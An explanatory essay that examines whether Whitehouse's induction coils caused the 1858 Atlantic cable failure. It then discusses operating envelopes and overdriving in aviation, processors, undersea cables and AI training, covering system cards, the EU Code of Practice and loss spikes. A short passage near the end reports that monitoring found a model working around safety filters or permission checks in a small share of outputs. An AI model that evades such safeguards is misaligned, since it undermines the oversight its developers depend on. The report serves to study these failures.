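| 2,000 volts | 1.3 kV/mm | 4 kV/mm |
| 10,000 volts | 6.3 kV/mm | 20 kV/mm |
| 15,000 volts | 9.4 kV/mm | 30 kV/mm |

Hunt gives no breakdown strength for the gutta-percha of 1857, so these figures do not settle whether the coils could have punctured intact insulation. Whitehouse sent coil pulses through the stored cable at Devonport for months, and it could still carry messages in August, which suggests that intact gutta-percha could withstand the coils for some time. But this evidence is weak because the cable was dry and the tests may have begun to damage it.

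The table is also based on the full voltage reaching the conductor, which almost certainly did not happen. A coil produces its longest spark when nothing else is connected to it, and a connected cable draws charge and lowers the voltage. At the capacitance estimated earlier, charging just ten nautical miles of the cable to 10,000 volts would take about 70 joules, enough to lift a seven-kilogram weight by a metre. The coil would have had to supply that energy in a single short pulse. The spark figures are therefore best treated as an upper limit.

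### Varley's experiment

Varley tested the coils on damaged insulation in September 1858, when he was electrician of the Electric and International Telegraph Company. *The Spectator* printed part of his report. He took a wire covered with gutta-percha, made a small cut down to the metal, and bent the wire so that the cut closed. He put the wire in a jug of seawater connected to earth and attached it to the Atlantic cable. The coils then drove current into both the cable and the cut wire.

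Even with the cable attached, the current from a few signals burned a cut that had been pressed shut into a hole almost a tenth of an inch across. Varley then disconnected the cable, so that the whole discharge went through the test wire. It burned a hole half an inch long, and scorched gutta-percha floated to the surface. The difference shows how much the cable had weakened the discharge from the coils.

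Varley concluded that the coils had quite possibly damaged the insulation, and that with "more moderate power" the cable might still have been working. He had good grounds for suspecting the coils, since the cable had faults and he had shown what coils did to a fault. He had no comparable test to support his claim about moderate power. He also had not tried the coils on uncut gutta-percha, so his experiment cannot show that they would have ruined a good cable.

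Another difficulty is that Varley's jug stood right beside the coils, while his measurements placed the main fault between 245 and 300 miles from Valentia. Thomson's equation gives a rough idea of how much of a short pulse would have got that far. The next table uses the earlier cable figures and assumes that the fault was 270 nautical miles from Valentia and, generously, that the coil put a full 10,000 volts on the end of the cable. The length of Whitehouse's pulses is uncertain, so the table shows results for two lengths.

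| Where the coil was | Distance to the main fault | Peak voltage there, pulse of 0.01 seconds | Peak voltage there, pulse of 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valentia | 270 nautical miles | About 700 volts | About 4,300 volts |
| Newfoundland | About 1,730 nautical miles | Under 20 volts | Under 200 volts |

Whitehouse's few days of coil signalling could have seriously strained the main fault, particularly if the copper there was off-centre. De Sauty's coils ran for much longer but could hardly have strained it. They were more of a danger to weak places near Newfoundland.

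Varley feared that the current from Newfoundland would eat away the copper where seawater had reached it. Corrosion of this kind needs current but not high voltage, so ordinary signalling could also make an open fault worse. He also suspected a second fault, perhaps 500 miles from Ireland, and believed from his data that a fault had existed aboard the *Agamemnon* before the cable went into the sea.

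### Whitehouse's dismissal and defence

When the board dismissed Whitehouse on 17 August, it had no evidence about any of this. It complained that he had turned France away and interfered with the cable in the harbour. Whitehouse had kept the harbour work quiet because he thought it would be quick and feared that news of even a minor fault would start a panic and hurt the company. He sent out Samuel Canning, one of Bright's engineers, on 14 August, again on the 16th after the directors had forbidden it, and a third time as he left for London on the 18th. On the last trip Canning cut out the suspect length and replaced it. A month later Russell went through the station's logs and concluded that the repair had done no good and had made the signals worse in some ways.

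Thomson had reluctantly voted for the dismissal. In his letter of 21 August he withdrew his consent, asked for a committee to investigate, and proposed that Whitehouse work with him in the meantime. He thought Whitehouse had behaved badly towards France, but wrote that he had done his proper work in a "thoroughly sufficient and successful manner". He did not complain in the letter that the coils had harmed the cable. The board answered that the issue was insubordination, and Whitehouse refused to return without an honourable apology. By mid-September Thomson had broken with him too, because Whitehouse still claimed to have received the messages on his own relays.

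Whitehouse defended himself in pamphlets and letters to the newspapers. He said that poor manufacture and rough handling had destroyed the cable, and that his instruments would have worked admirably on one that had been properly made and laid (Hunt, 1996, *Scientists, engineers and Wildman Whitehouse*). He was largely right about the manufacture and handling, but his claim about the instruments is much harder to believe. By Hearder's account, they had transmitted only about one word a minute at Devonport, before the cable was laid.

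He also conceded more than his critics usually mention. He admitted drawing "incautious and over-sanguine" conclusions from his early experiments. In December 1858 he accepted that strong batteries or his "gigantic induction coils" could injure a cable that was already faulty, and a year later he told the official inquiry that strong currents would "augment the mischief" at an existing flaw. He denied only that his own use of the coils had done so. But he had used them for several days on a cable that was already flawed, so his denial is hard to reconcile with the rest of his evidence.

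### The Joint Committee

The British government and the Atlantic Telegraph Company set up a Joint Committee in 1859, after a government-backed cable in the Red Sea had also failed. The company and the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, each appointed four members. They included Varley, who had already reported against the coils, and Saward, who had signed the telegram ordering Whitehouse to leave the cable alone. Hunt agrees with the historians Crosbie Smith and Norton Wise that the membership was heavily weighted against Whitehouse. When Whitehouse testified, Saward and the chairman, Douglas Galton, assumed that he had designed the cable, although the minutes of Saward's own company showed otherwise.

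The committee completed its report in April 1861. Hunt dates its publication to that year, but PBS says it did not come out until July 1863. The committee found that undersea cables in general had failed from "causes which might have been guarded against had adequate preliminary investigation been made". In this finding it blamed poor preparation and did not mention voltage. It expected a well-insulated and properly protected cable to last for many years if it was "made with care, and tested underwater throughout its progress", but hardly any of this had been done in 1857.

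PBS adds that Whitehouse's "erroneous science" did damage alongside Field's haste, but that wording is PBS's, not the committee's. *Redeeming Failure* (2020), the next chapter of Hunt's book, describes the report's main lesson as the need for consistent methods and standard materials. The chapter also argues that supporters of ocean telegraphy had already tried to blame Whitehouse as much as they could, so that investors would believe the failure came from correctable errors and a cable across an ocean was still possible.

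### How much of the blame belongs to the voltage

Whitehouse was easy to blame because he was neither an established scientist nor an experienced telegraph engineer, and nobody else used his instruments. In his 1996 article, Hunt calls him a convenient "fall guy" because the industry could disown him without discrediting Field, Bright or the manufacturers, who arguably bore at least as much responsibility. Hunt still thinks Whitehouse deserved a substantial share of the blame. Ashworth, writing for the Linda Hall Library, considers Hunt's book the most thorough and even-handed treatment of the question.

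Other researchers also point to what happened before August 1858. Hunt cites a 1985 article by Donard de Cogan, a historian of telegraphy, on the poor state of the cable before it was laid, though Hunt had earlier called the article useful but "marred by several errors". Green (2011) goes further, defending Whitehouse as a scapegoat whose good work people have forgotten. Bill Burns, who runs the Atlantic Cable website, replied to Green that Whitehouse's determination never to be proved wrong and his public fight with the directors can hardly have helped him.

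Nobody has shown that the coils could have destroyed a sound cable, so the usual story that they caused the failure, which PBS still tells, may be incomplete. *The Spectator*'s report of Varley's experiment covers only insulation that he had cut on purpose. The cable had shown signs of a fault while the ships were still laying it. *Oil as an Insulator*, a later recollection by a promoter of oil insulation, lists the coils as one of several possible causes, along with lightning and tiny manufacturing flaws that grew worse under water.

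The cable would probably have failed even without the coils. By April 1861 companies and governments had laid 11,364 miles of undersea cable, of which little more than 3,000 miles still worked. Whitehouse can't have caused much of that loss, because his only job in the industry after 1858 was as a consultant on a Mediterranean cable in 1861. The Atlantic cable already had melted insulation, repeated splices, storm damage and at least one likely fault when it went into the water. Its signals also kept fading after Valentia had largely switched to Daniell cells.

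The high voltage was therefore most likely a contributing cause. It was unnecessary for sending messages, and there is no good evidence that it could have destroyed a healthy cable. But the coils could burn open an existing fault, and the cable probably already had one during the few days they were in steady use at Valentia. Varley may have been right that gentler treatment would have kept the cable working into late September or beyond. Nobody can now work out how much sooner the cable failed because of the coils, since Whitehouse had no reliable way to measure the fault before he began sending pulses through the cable.

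## What counts as running a system past its tested limits

In August 1858 nobody knew how many volts the laid cable could bear, so it is hard to say whether Whitehouse exceeded a limit. Aviation has had to define limits much more exactly, and this section takes most of its terms from there.

### Envelopes, limits and margins

An operating envelope is the range of conditions in which tests or analysis have shown a system to work acceptably. The best-known example is an aircraft's flight envelope, which SKYbrary's *Flight Envelope* (2025) defines by airspeed together with altitude or load factor. Load factor, the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight, is 1 in straight and level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees. An aircraft that exceeds a published limit, for instance in a fast dive, is flying "outside the envelope".

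The American rule for large aircraft, *Flight maneuvering envelope* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an aircraft to be strong enough at "each combination of airspeed and load factor" on and inside the envelope's boundary. Speed and load must be checked together because at low speed a wing stalls before it can produce enough lift to break itself, but at high speed a sharp pull on the controls can overload it.

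A characterised limit is a measured boundary of the envelope. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) allows aircraft makers to calculate the loads on a structure, but requires them to check their methods against loads measured in flight unless they have shown that the methods are reliable.

A safety margin is the gap between the conditions a system runs in and the conditions expected to make it fail. Regulations normally set this margin for aircraft structures with a factor of safety of 1.5, so engineers design a structure to carry one and a half times the largest load they expect in service. If the largest expected load factor is 2.5, the structure has to survive 3.75.

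A rating is the limit a maker publishes for ordinary use. It is normally set below the point of failure, and the gap between the two is the safety margin. Exceeding the rating uses up some of that margin but may not break anything. Nobody can tell how large the margin is without knowing roughly where failure begins, so an operator who has never measured that point can run the system gently but can't be sure that doing so is safe.

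Automated driving has its own version of the envelope, the operational design domain, which covers conditions that can't be plotted on two axes. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) follows the engineering standard SAE J3016 in defining it as the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

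Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle drives safely in its domain, the conditions it was designed for, because the design alone doesn't prove this. They must also show that the vehicle detects when those conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a driver. Developers without enough evidence may have to narrow the domain.

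### Known, unmeasured and borrowed limits

Overdriving a system means raising a stress on it beyond its operating range to get more speed or output. The word covers three situations that should be judged differently.

Sometimes the operator exceeds a known limit, as when a pilot dives faster than the aircraft's published maximum speed. This kind of overdriving is the easiest to condemn, but also the easiest to control, because the pilot can see how far past the limit the aircraft is.

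Sometimes nobody has measured the limit. The operator may be well inside it or far beyond it, and will find out only if something breaks. Not knowing the limit excuses the operator only if measuring it was impossible or unreasonably expensive.

The limit can also be borrowed from tests on a different system or in different conditions. This is the hardest situation to notice, because the operator has a measurement. For example, tests on the Atlantic cable in its dry shed were a poor guide to how much current it would leak under the sea.

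Five questions help to sort out a particular case:

1. Which stress did the operator raise?
2. What range had anyone tested, on which system and in what conditions?
3. Who knew that range, and who knew that the system was outside it?
4. What did the operator gain?
5. What failed, and did the extra stress cause it?

A case counts as overdriving only if a stress on the system actually increased and went beyond what anyone had tested on that system in those conditions. The system doesn't have to fail, since an operator can overdrive it and be lucky. The remaining questions are who was to blame and whether the gain was worth the risk.

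### Processors, test flights and broken wings

A computer processor works in time with a clock signal, and its maker rates it for a certain clock speed. Overclocking means running the clock faster than that, often at a higher voltage, and it makes the chip hotter. The known limit being exceeded is the maker's rating. Makers apply one rating to many chips that vary slightly, so a good chip with good cooling may still be well below its own limit.

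A careful owner can find out how fast a chip runs without errors by raising the clock speed a little at a time and checking the computer's results. A speed well below the one that produced the first error becomes a new tested limit for that one chip, but only for the programs the owner ran and the temperature at the time. Heat and voltage also wear a chip out over years, which a weekend of tests will not reveal, so the chip's lifespan at the new speed remains untested.

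Test pilots also have to fly new aircraft beyond the tested range of speeds. They raise the speed in small steps. After each step, engineers compare their measurements with their predictions, and if the two disagree, the pilot goes no faster until the engineers understand why. This isn't overdriving as defined here, because the purpose is to measure the limit, not to get more out of the aircraft. The crew also know the risk and carry no passengers. An airline that sold seats on such a flight would be overdriving, even if it called the flight a test.

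Engineers can go further still and test to destruction, bending one wing until it breaks to find the limit for every other wing built the same way. The cable company could have tested short samples this way, and the three months that Whitehouse requested and Field refused might have allowed it. But the company would have learned more about sound gutta-percha than about the thinnest spot in 2,000 miles of it, which set the limit for the whole cable and which nobody had located.

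### Fibre cables that carry more than their design capacity

Many modern undersea cables carry far more than their builders planned and keep working, so they seem to be a counterexample. The Europe India Gateway, which runs 15,000 km from Britain to India, was originally designed to carry 3.84 terabits (trillion bits) per second. When the cable was nine years old, its owners hired the equipment maker Ciena to add another 24.3, according to the trade publication Capacity (2020). That makes a total of more than 28, over seven times the original figure.

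The increase can be much larger on older cables. Lightwave's *Xtera upgrades Americas 1 North* reports that new equipment from Xtera reached 1.3 terabits per second on each pair of fibres, more than 500 times the original design capacity. That implies an original capacity of roughly 2.5 gigabits per second, if the comparison is also per pair.

None of this required forcing the cable itself. Xtera's *Five Shades of Upgrades* explains that almost all upgrades so far have essentially changed the terminal equipment on land and left the cable and its repeaters (undersea amplifiers) in place. Better terminals pack more bits into the same band of light and add coded redundancy so that the receiver can correct errors. Taga, Yamada and colleagues (2002) used such error correction, among other techniques, in an experiment published by the optics society SPIE. Their paper, *Capacity upgrade for already-installed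 undersea cable system combined with advanced network configuration*, found that a transatlantic system could possibly carry three times its designed capacity.

The design capacity was therefore a forecast of output with the terminals of the time, not the most the glass could withstand. An upgrade uses up some margin, because noise more easily corrupts tightly packed signals. But engineers can measure the error rate on the actual cable before they sell the new capacity, so the upgrade isn't overdriving, even though output rises enormously.

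Owners also save a lot of time by upgrading a cable instead of building a new one. Submarine Telecoms Forum's *Upgrading Cable Systems* (2013), an article about Xtera's business, puts a typical upgrade at less than eight months and a new long-distance cable at an average of three years. Xtera sells upgrades, so it has a reason to present them favourably, but the difference is large.

Thomson's mirror galvanometer improved the equipment at the end of the 1858 cable, as new terminals do for modern cables, whereas Whitehouse's coils put more strain on the cable itself.

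### The 1858 cable

In 1858 the stress on the cable was voltage, and no one had measured how much the cable could withstand. Whitehouse's months of coil tests on the stored cable did not establish a limit, because he was measuring signals rather than looking for the voltage at which the insulation broke down.

He knew of a danger, since his letter to De Sauty shows that he expected a coil's current to escape through any nearby fault, and Saward had warned him about battery power. The coils gained him almost nothing, because his relays never worked and the galvanometer needed only a small battery. The insulation failed at places that were probably already damaged, and the coils most likely made at least one of them worse.

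A fairer criticism of Whitehouse is therefore that he put a very high, unmeasured stress on a cable he suspected was faulty when a gentler method was available, not that he ignored a known limit. The directors share the blame for the missing measurement.

### What envelope an AI model has

An AI model has no single equivalent of voltage. Its behaviour depends on many settings, and developers test some of them in detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, reports such tests. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos blocks less and is available to vetted organisations.

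By default, Anthropic ran its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. It averaged the scores over five attempts. The context window never exceeded a million tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes.

| Setting | Range in the tests | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Five levels in some coding tests, maximum in most others | On FrontierCode's main set of coding tasks, Fable scored best at medium effort, with 50.9% |
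| Tools | With and without | 65.0% with tools and 60.9% without on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions |
| Context length | Up to a million tokens | 87.6% of checks passed when Fable rebuilt programs from scratch |
| Safeguards | Fable's and Mythos's | 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of technical tasks |
| Length of task | Tasks on which the strongest models often work for nearly 20 hours | Fable averaged 0.57 out of 1 on FrontierSWE, a set of long engineering projects |

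The gap between Fable and Mythos may come from safeguards that blocked parts of some tasks. But the gap is only about twice the combined statistical error, so chance could account for some of it.

The result for reasoning effort matters more for the idea of an envelope, because it shows that a test at one effort setting doesn't cover the others. Fable's score on FrontierCode rose up to medium effort and then fell. At higher effort, Fable solved more of the tasks correctly but also made more small changes that nobody had asked for, which the test counts as failures. A wing is different, because one that holds at the highest load will also hold at lower ones, so engineers can test the extreme and trust the rest.

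A model's tested limits also depend on its instructions. Anthropic found that its model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt used on Anthropic's website. A system prompt is text that the model receives before the user's first message. A business that quotes those results but uses the same model with a different system prompt is relying on a limit tested under different instructions.

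Anyone who applies the results to a later model is also running a system past its tested limits. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade ten weeks after this card, with an optional fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the input price. Whether a faster mode puts more stress on the system depends on how it gains speed. If the same calculation runs on more hardware, the answers should stay the same and the ordinary tests still apply. If the speed comes from less exact arithmetic, someone would need to test the model again.

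### How the rules treat margins and re-testing

The European Union has written some of these ideas into its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) dates the final version to July 2025. The relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models.

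Companies that sign the Code must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and include a safety margin in that decision. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model may become more capable after the assessment, that the tests may have failed to bring out its full abilities, and that people may get around the safeguards. The Code gives no number comparable to the 1.5 safety factor for aircraft, so each company chooses a margin and justifies it to the EU's AI Office.

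The Code's rules on re-testing are more definite. Before release, a company must list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. It must update its report if the model's abilities change materially, for example through further training, access to more tools or more computing power for each answer. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full new assessment before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The weak point is the word "materially", because the company is the first to judge whether a change is large enough to require an update.

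The Code also lets a company rely on another model's limits. The company can skip some duties for a new model if it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor differences, and the company must not foresee any new kind of risk or know of any difference that would materially increase risk. But a model that was on sale before the Code came out can serve as the reference if the company knows it well and has no other reason to think it unsafe. That model may never have gone through the Code's full assessment.

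Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) contains a similar argument. Anthropic had already judged that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, meaning risk from a model acting against its developers' intentions. It reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, and it had found no new worrying tendencies in Opus 5. Such a comparison is only as reliable as the judgement of the earlier model. By 1 September, Anthropic had raised its general assessment of alignment risk from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

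Companies also have their own frameworks. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic regularly tests its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishes the results. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as the previous version. In cybersecurity, where the model had become more capable, it chose "a wider safety margin", so its filters also block some harmless requests.

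OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets thresholds, and GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to cross the "critical" one for cybersecurity. According to the analyst Patience (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, this triggered new internal safeguards and a phased release, with access depending on trust. OpenAI's later *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

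These capability thresholds mark the point where a model becomes too good at a dangerous task, whereas a wing's limit marks the point where it stops working. A model can stay below every capability threshold and still delete a user's files on a long task. Developers therefore also need ordinary operating limits, but the frameworks mostly address dangerous capabilities.

### Can anyone draw an envelope for open-ended inputs?

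A sceptic could object that nobody can define the tested limits of a general-purpose model. It accepts any text, nobody can list everything that people will type, and requests can't be ordered on a single scale as speeds can. Automated driving has a similar problem. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* describes the design domain of a level 5 vehicle, which can drive everywhere, as unlimited, so testers have no boundary to check.

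Many of the stresses on a model can be measured, such as the length of its context, the hours it works alone, the number of tools it has and the computing power it uses. The EU's Code suggests running lighter tests when a model reaches set points on measures like these. A developer that tests a model on tasks of up to 20 hours and then sells it for week-long tasks has gone beyond the tested range, whatever the tasks are about. The Code also requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed list of questions.

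This answers the objection only in part, because the settings combine. Five levels of effort, tools on or off, two sets of safeguards and five bands of context length already make 100 combinations. Aircraft engineers also face many combinations, but they can use well-tested physics to calculate what happens between the points they measure. AI developers have nothing as reliable, and the FrontierCode scores show that changing even one setting can raise or lower performance.

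Testing can also miss rare failures. If a model fails with probability p on each request, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A thousand tests without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, assuming that the tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning, added six days after publication, that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

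Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. At exactly that rate, a thousand tests would have less than a 10 per cent chance of catching a single case, and a 95 per cent chance would require about 30,000 tests. A service handling a million requests a day would produce about a hundred cases daily. When failures are this rare, a developer can go far beyond the tested range just by serving more requests, without changing any setting.

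## Training pushed too fast or too hard

The learning rate used to train an AI model is roughly comparable to the voltage on a cable, though a finished model has no single setting like it. The rate sets how much each training step changes the model's numbers. A higher rate can finish training sooner, but above a certain limit the steps start to make the model worse.

### The learning rate and its limit

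Training works by lowering the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on its training examples. Take a model with only one adjustable number, w, and suppose that its loss is

L = ½hw²

The loss is lowest at w = 0. The curvature, h, describes how sharply the loss bends around that point, so a large h means a steep, narrow valley. The slope at any point is hw. Gradient descent, the basic method of training, moves w downhill by the slope times the learning rate, η:

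new w = w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If this factor is between −1 and 1, w shrinks towards zero. If it is below −1, each step carries w across the valley to a higher point on the other side. The factor equals −1 when η = 2/h, so training diverges at any learning rate above 2/h.

With h = 10, the limit is 0.2. The table starts from w = 1, where the loss is 5.

| Learning rate | Factor per step | w after 10 steps | Loss after 10 steps |
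|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 0.20 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 2.6 | 34 |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | 58 | About 16,600 |

The best rate in this example is only half the limit, so there is no reason to go near 0.2. But real models have billions of adjustable numbers, and the loss curves sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others. The sharpest curvature sets the limit, while the gentlest determines how long training takes. Suppose the example had a second number with a curvature of 0.1. It would take about 69 steps to get halfway to its best value at a rate of 0.1, but only about 36 at 0.19. Developers therefore have a good reason to train close to the limit.

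In a real network the limit also moves during training. In one experiment in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), a network trained at a rate of 2/200 until its sharpest curvature reached 200, the limit for that rate. When the experimenters cut the rate to 2/300, the curvature started rising again. Large networks often cross the boundary without becoming unstable, according to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026). The formula is exact for the simple valley above but only a rough guide for a real network, so engineers have to find out by experiment how fast they can train.

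### Loss spikes

Large training runs often have loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss after a long smooth fall. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reproduces one in a model with just two adjustable numbers. The model starts where the loss curves too sharply for the learning rate, so each step overshoots and the loss rises. The growing jumps then carry the model to a flatter region, where the same rate is safe. At a rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps before the model settles at a curvature of 2.01, just under the limit of 2/0.95, or 2.11. At high enough rates it never recovers. Nobody yet knows whether spikes in the largest runs happen this way.

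Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model with 540 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), had about 20 spikes during training. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's engineers went back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it. The team behind OPT, another large model, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

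PaLM's method allowed the run to finish, but it may not have removed the cause of the spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested a similar remedy by skipping every batch with an unusually high loss and restoring an earlier state of the optimiser, the part of the software that turns slopes into steps. The spikes came back later. The paper also compares two runs that differed only in their random starting point, and only one spiked. Both results suggest the instability builds up in the model and the optimiser, regardless of what data comes next. But the model in that comparison had 162 million parameters, less than 1/3,000 of PaLM's count, so the result may not hold at PaLM's scale.

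Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent spikes before their main run began. Their report, *Kimi K2*, describes a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They wanted to use an optimiser called Muon because models trained with it learned more from each token than those trained with the usual optimiser. But Muon often made the model's attention logits grow out of control. These scores determine how much each token in a text draws on each of the others. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, the largest logits quickly passed 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable.

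The remedy, QK-Clip, checks the largest logit, S, in each part of the attention system after every step. Two sets of weights are multiplied together to produce the logit. If S is over 100, QK-Clip multiplies both sets by √(100/S). For a logit of 400, this halves both sets and so cuts the logit to a quarter, or 100. Kimi K2's attention design needed a slightly more complicated version. In the main run, the logits soon hit the cap, and after about 30 per cent of the steps they began to settle below it by themselves. The run used 15.5 trillion tokens and had no loss spikes.

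This case does well on the five questions from the previous section. The stress was a faster optimiser on a much larger model. The engineers had seen it cause trouble in a trial, knew roughly the level at which that happened, and kept the main run well below it. The model learned more per token, and nothing failed. The cap of 100 works like a maker's rating, because the team chose it with room to spare and did not need to know the exact level at which training breaks down.

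### Approaching the limit on purpose

Training teams usually expect some instability and plan for it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes such planning in unusual detail for a family of open models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. The team first tested learning rates on small models. The best rate fell roughly with the square root of the parameter count, so a model four times as large needed about half the rate. The team used this rule to set the rates for the large models. In the first phase of the largest run, the rate started at a ten-thousandth of its peak and climbed over 4,500 steps.

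The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. Every half hour a monitoring program checked the recent losses, and if they had stayed too high for ten steps in a row, it restarted the run from a checkpoint saved before they rose. Engineers stepped in when this didn't work. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within a few steps of it. The run got past that point only when the engineers went back to step 196,000. If the replay used the same data, as seems likely, this is more evidence that the data alone does not cause a spike.

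The team rolled the largest model back past its latest checkpoint 40 times in 450,000 steps of main training, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens, which was 2 per cent of the first phase. In that phase, 69 per cent of the spikes happened in stretches of training that the team later discarded, so they never affected the finished model.

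Most of the runs kept the learning rate at its peak throughout, whereas the rate for the team's earlier model, K2-V2, fell gradually. Nearly all of K2-V2's spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training. In the new model most like it, only about half did, and the team suspects the constant high rate is the reason. The smallest new model, whose rate did fall, had 91 per cent of its spikes early on. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the models also differed in size.

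This was overdriving by the earlier definition, since nobody had tested that learning rate on a model of that size for that long. But the engineers knew they were outside the tested range, and they could undo most of the damage without losing much. They couldn't have relied on early warnings instead, because the size of the slope, an obvious thing to watch, gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike.

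Small trial runs can also miss the limit. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The team chose a learning rate by extrapolating from smaller models, but a preliminary run at that rate had a sharp spike that none of the smaller models had shown. The engineers then reproduced the failure in a model with fewer layers but the same width and number of active experts, so a smaller test could have revealed the problem earlier if it had kept those features. The team stopped the spikes by penalising very large outputs from the experts.

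Learning rate is only one possible cause of spikes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) found that spikes consistently came with extreme values in the expert layers, and capped those values. *InfiX-V1* (2026) blames most of its spikes on such extreme values and on arithmetic with too few digits. That team added its cap in the middle of training, after obvious spikes had appeared. Using fewer digits can also speed up training, so precision is another setting that developers push for speed.

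### Fast sampling in reinforcement learning

Rounding errors do more harm in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. To save time, developers generate the answers with fast inference software and calculate the updates with separate training software.

The two programs should give every token the same probability, but their results can differ because they add numbers in different orders and round as they go. Most developers use a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps only eight binary digits of precision. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256, while adding the two ones together first gives 258. An older format, FP16, keeps eleven binary digits and gives 258 both ways, but it covers a much narrower range of numbers.

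Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but a few are large. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a single token could set off a collapse. The sampling software might give a token a probability above 0.4 when the training software gave it only 0.01. The update rule assumes that the two probabilities are the same, so unless the token's weight is multiplied by 0.01/0.4, the token has forty times too much influence on the update.

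*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number format was responsible. It used 1,460 maths problems that a small model solved between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, so a sound training method should bring the model's accuracy close to 100 per cent. With BF16, a standard algorithm peaked at 73 per cent in one software framework and 84 per cent in another, and then collapsed. With FP16 for both sampling and training, even a simple algorithm reached about 99 per cent.

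The researchers also kept BF16 for training and sampled with FP32, a more exact 32-bit format. This run was stable too, but sampling took nearly three times as long. In this experiment, the fast, imprecise sampling made training unstable. FP16 removed most of the problem without any loss of speed, so the developers hadn't needed to accept the risk.

BF16 had a good record before anyone used it for reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues found that a model answered competition maths questions about equally well in BF16, FP16 and FP32. On one set with long answers, it scored 62.4, 63.1 and 62.4 per cent respectively. Teams that chose BF16 for reinforcement learning were therefore relying on a limit established in other uses. A rounding error in an ordinary answer usually does no harm, but in reinforcement learning it changes the next update, which changes all later answers.

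Changing the number format changes the whole calculation, so this experiment could not fully isolate the mismatch between the two programs. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated it by building sampling software that matched the training software bit for bit. With ordinary fast sampling, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until step 280 and then got worse, and its average reward in training fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the exact sampler, it kept improving and reached 0.753. On a separate set of maths problems, the two runs ended at 0.067 and 0.534 respectively. The mismatch was the only difference between the runs, so it must have caused the collapse.

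The two papers report different results on warning signs because they measured different things. Qi and colleagues saw the gap between the training software and the sampler widen before every collapse, and suggest using it as an early warning. In the 2026 experiments, a common measure of how far the model had moved stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. That measure compared the training software's probabilities only with its own earlier ones, so it could not show a disagreement with the sampler. Engineers can detect such a disagreement only by comparing the two programs directly.

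Developers can gain more speed by letting the sampler use an old copy of the model while training continues, so that neither has to wait for the other. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effect of old copies from the effect of rounding. The effect of rounding stayed about the same size during training, but the effect of old copies compounded, because each distorted update moved the model further from the copy that was generating the answers.

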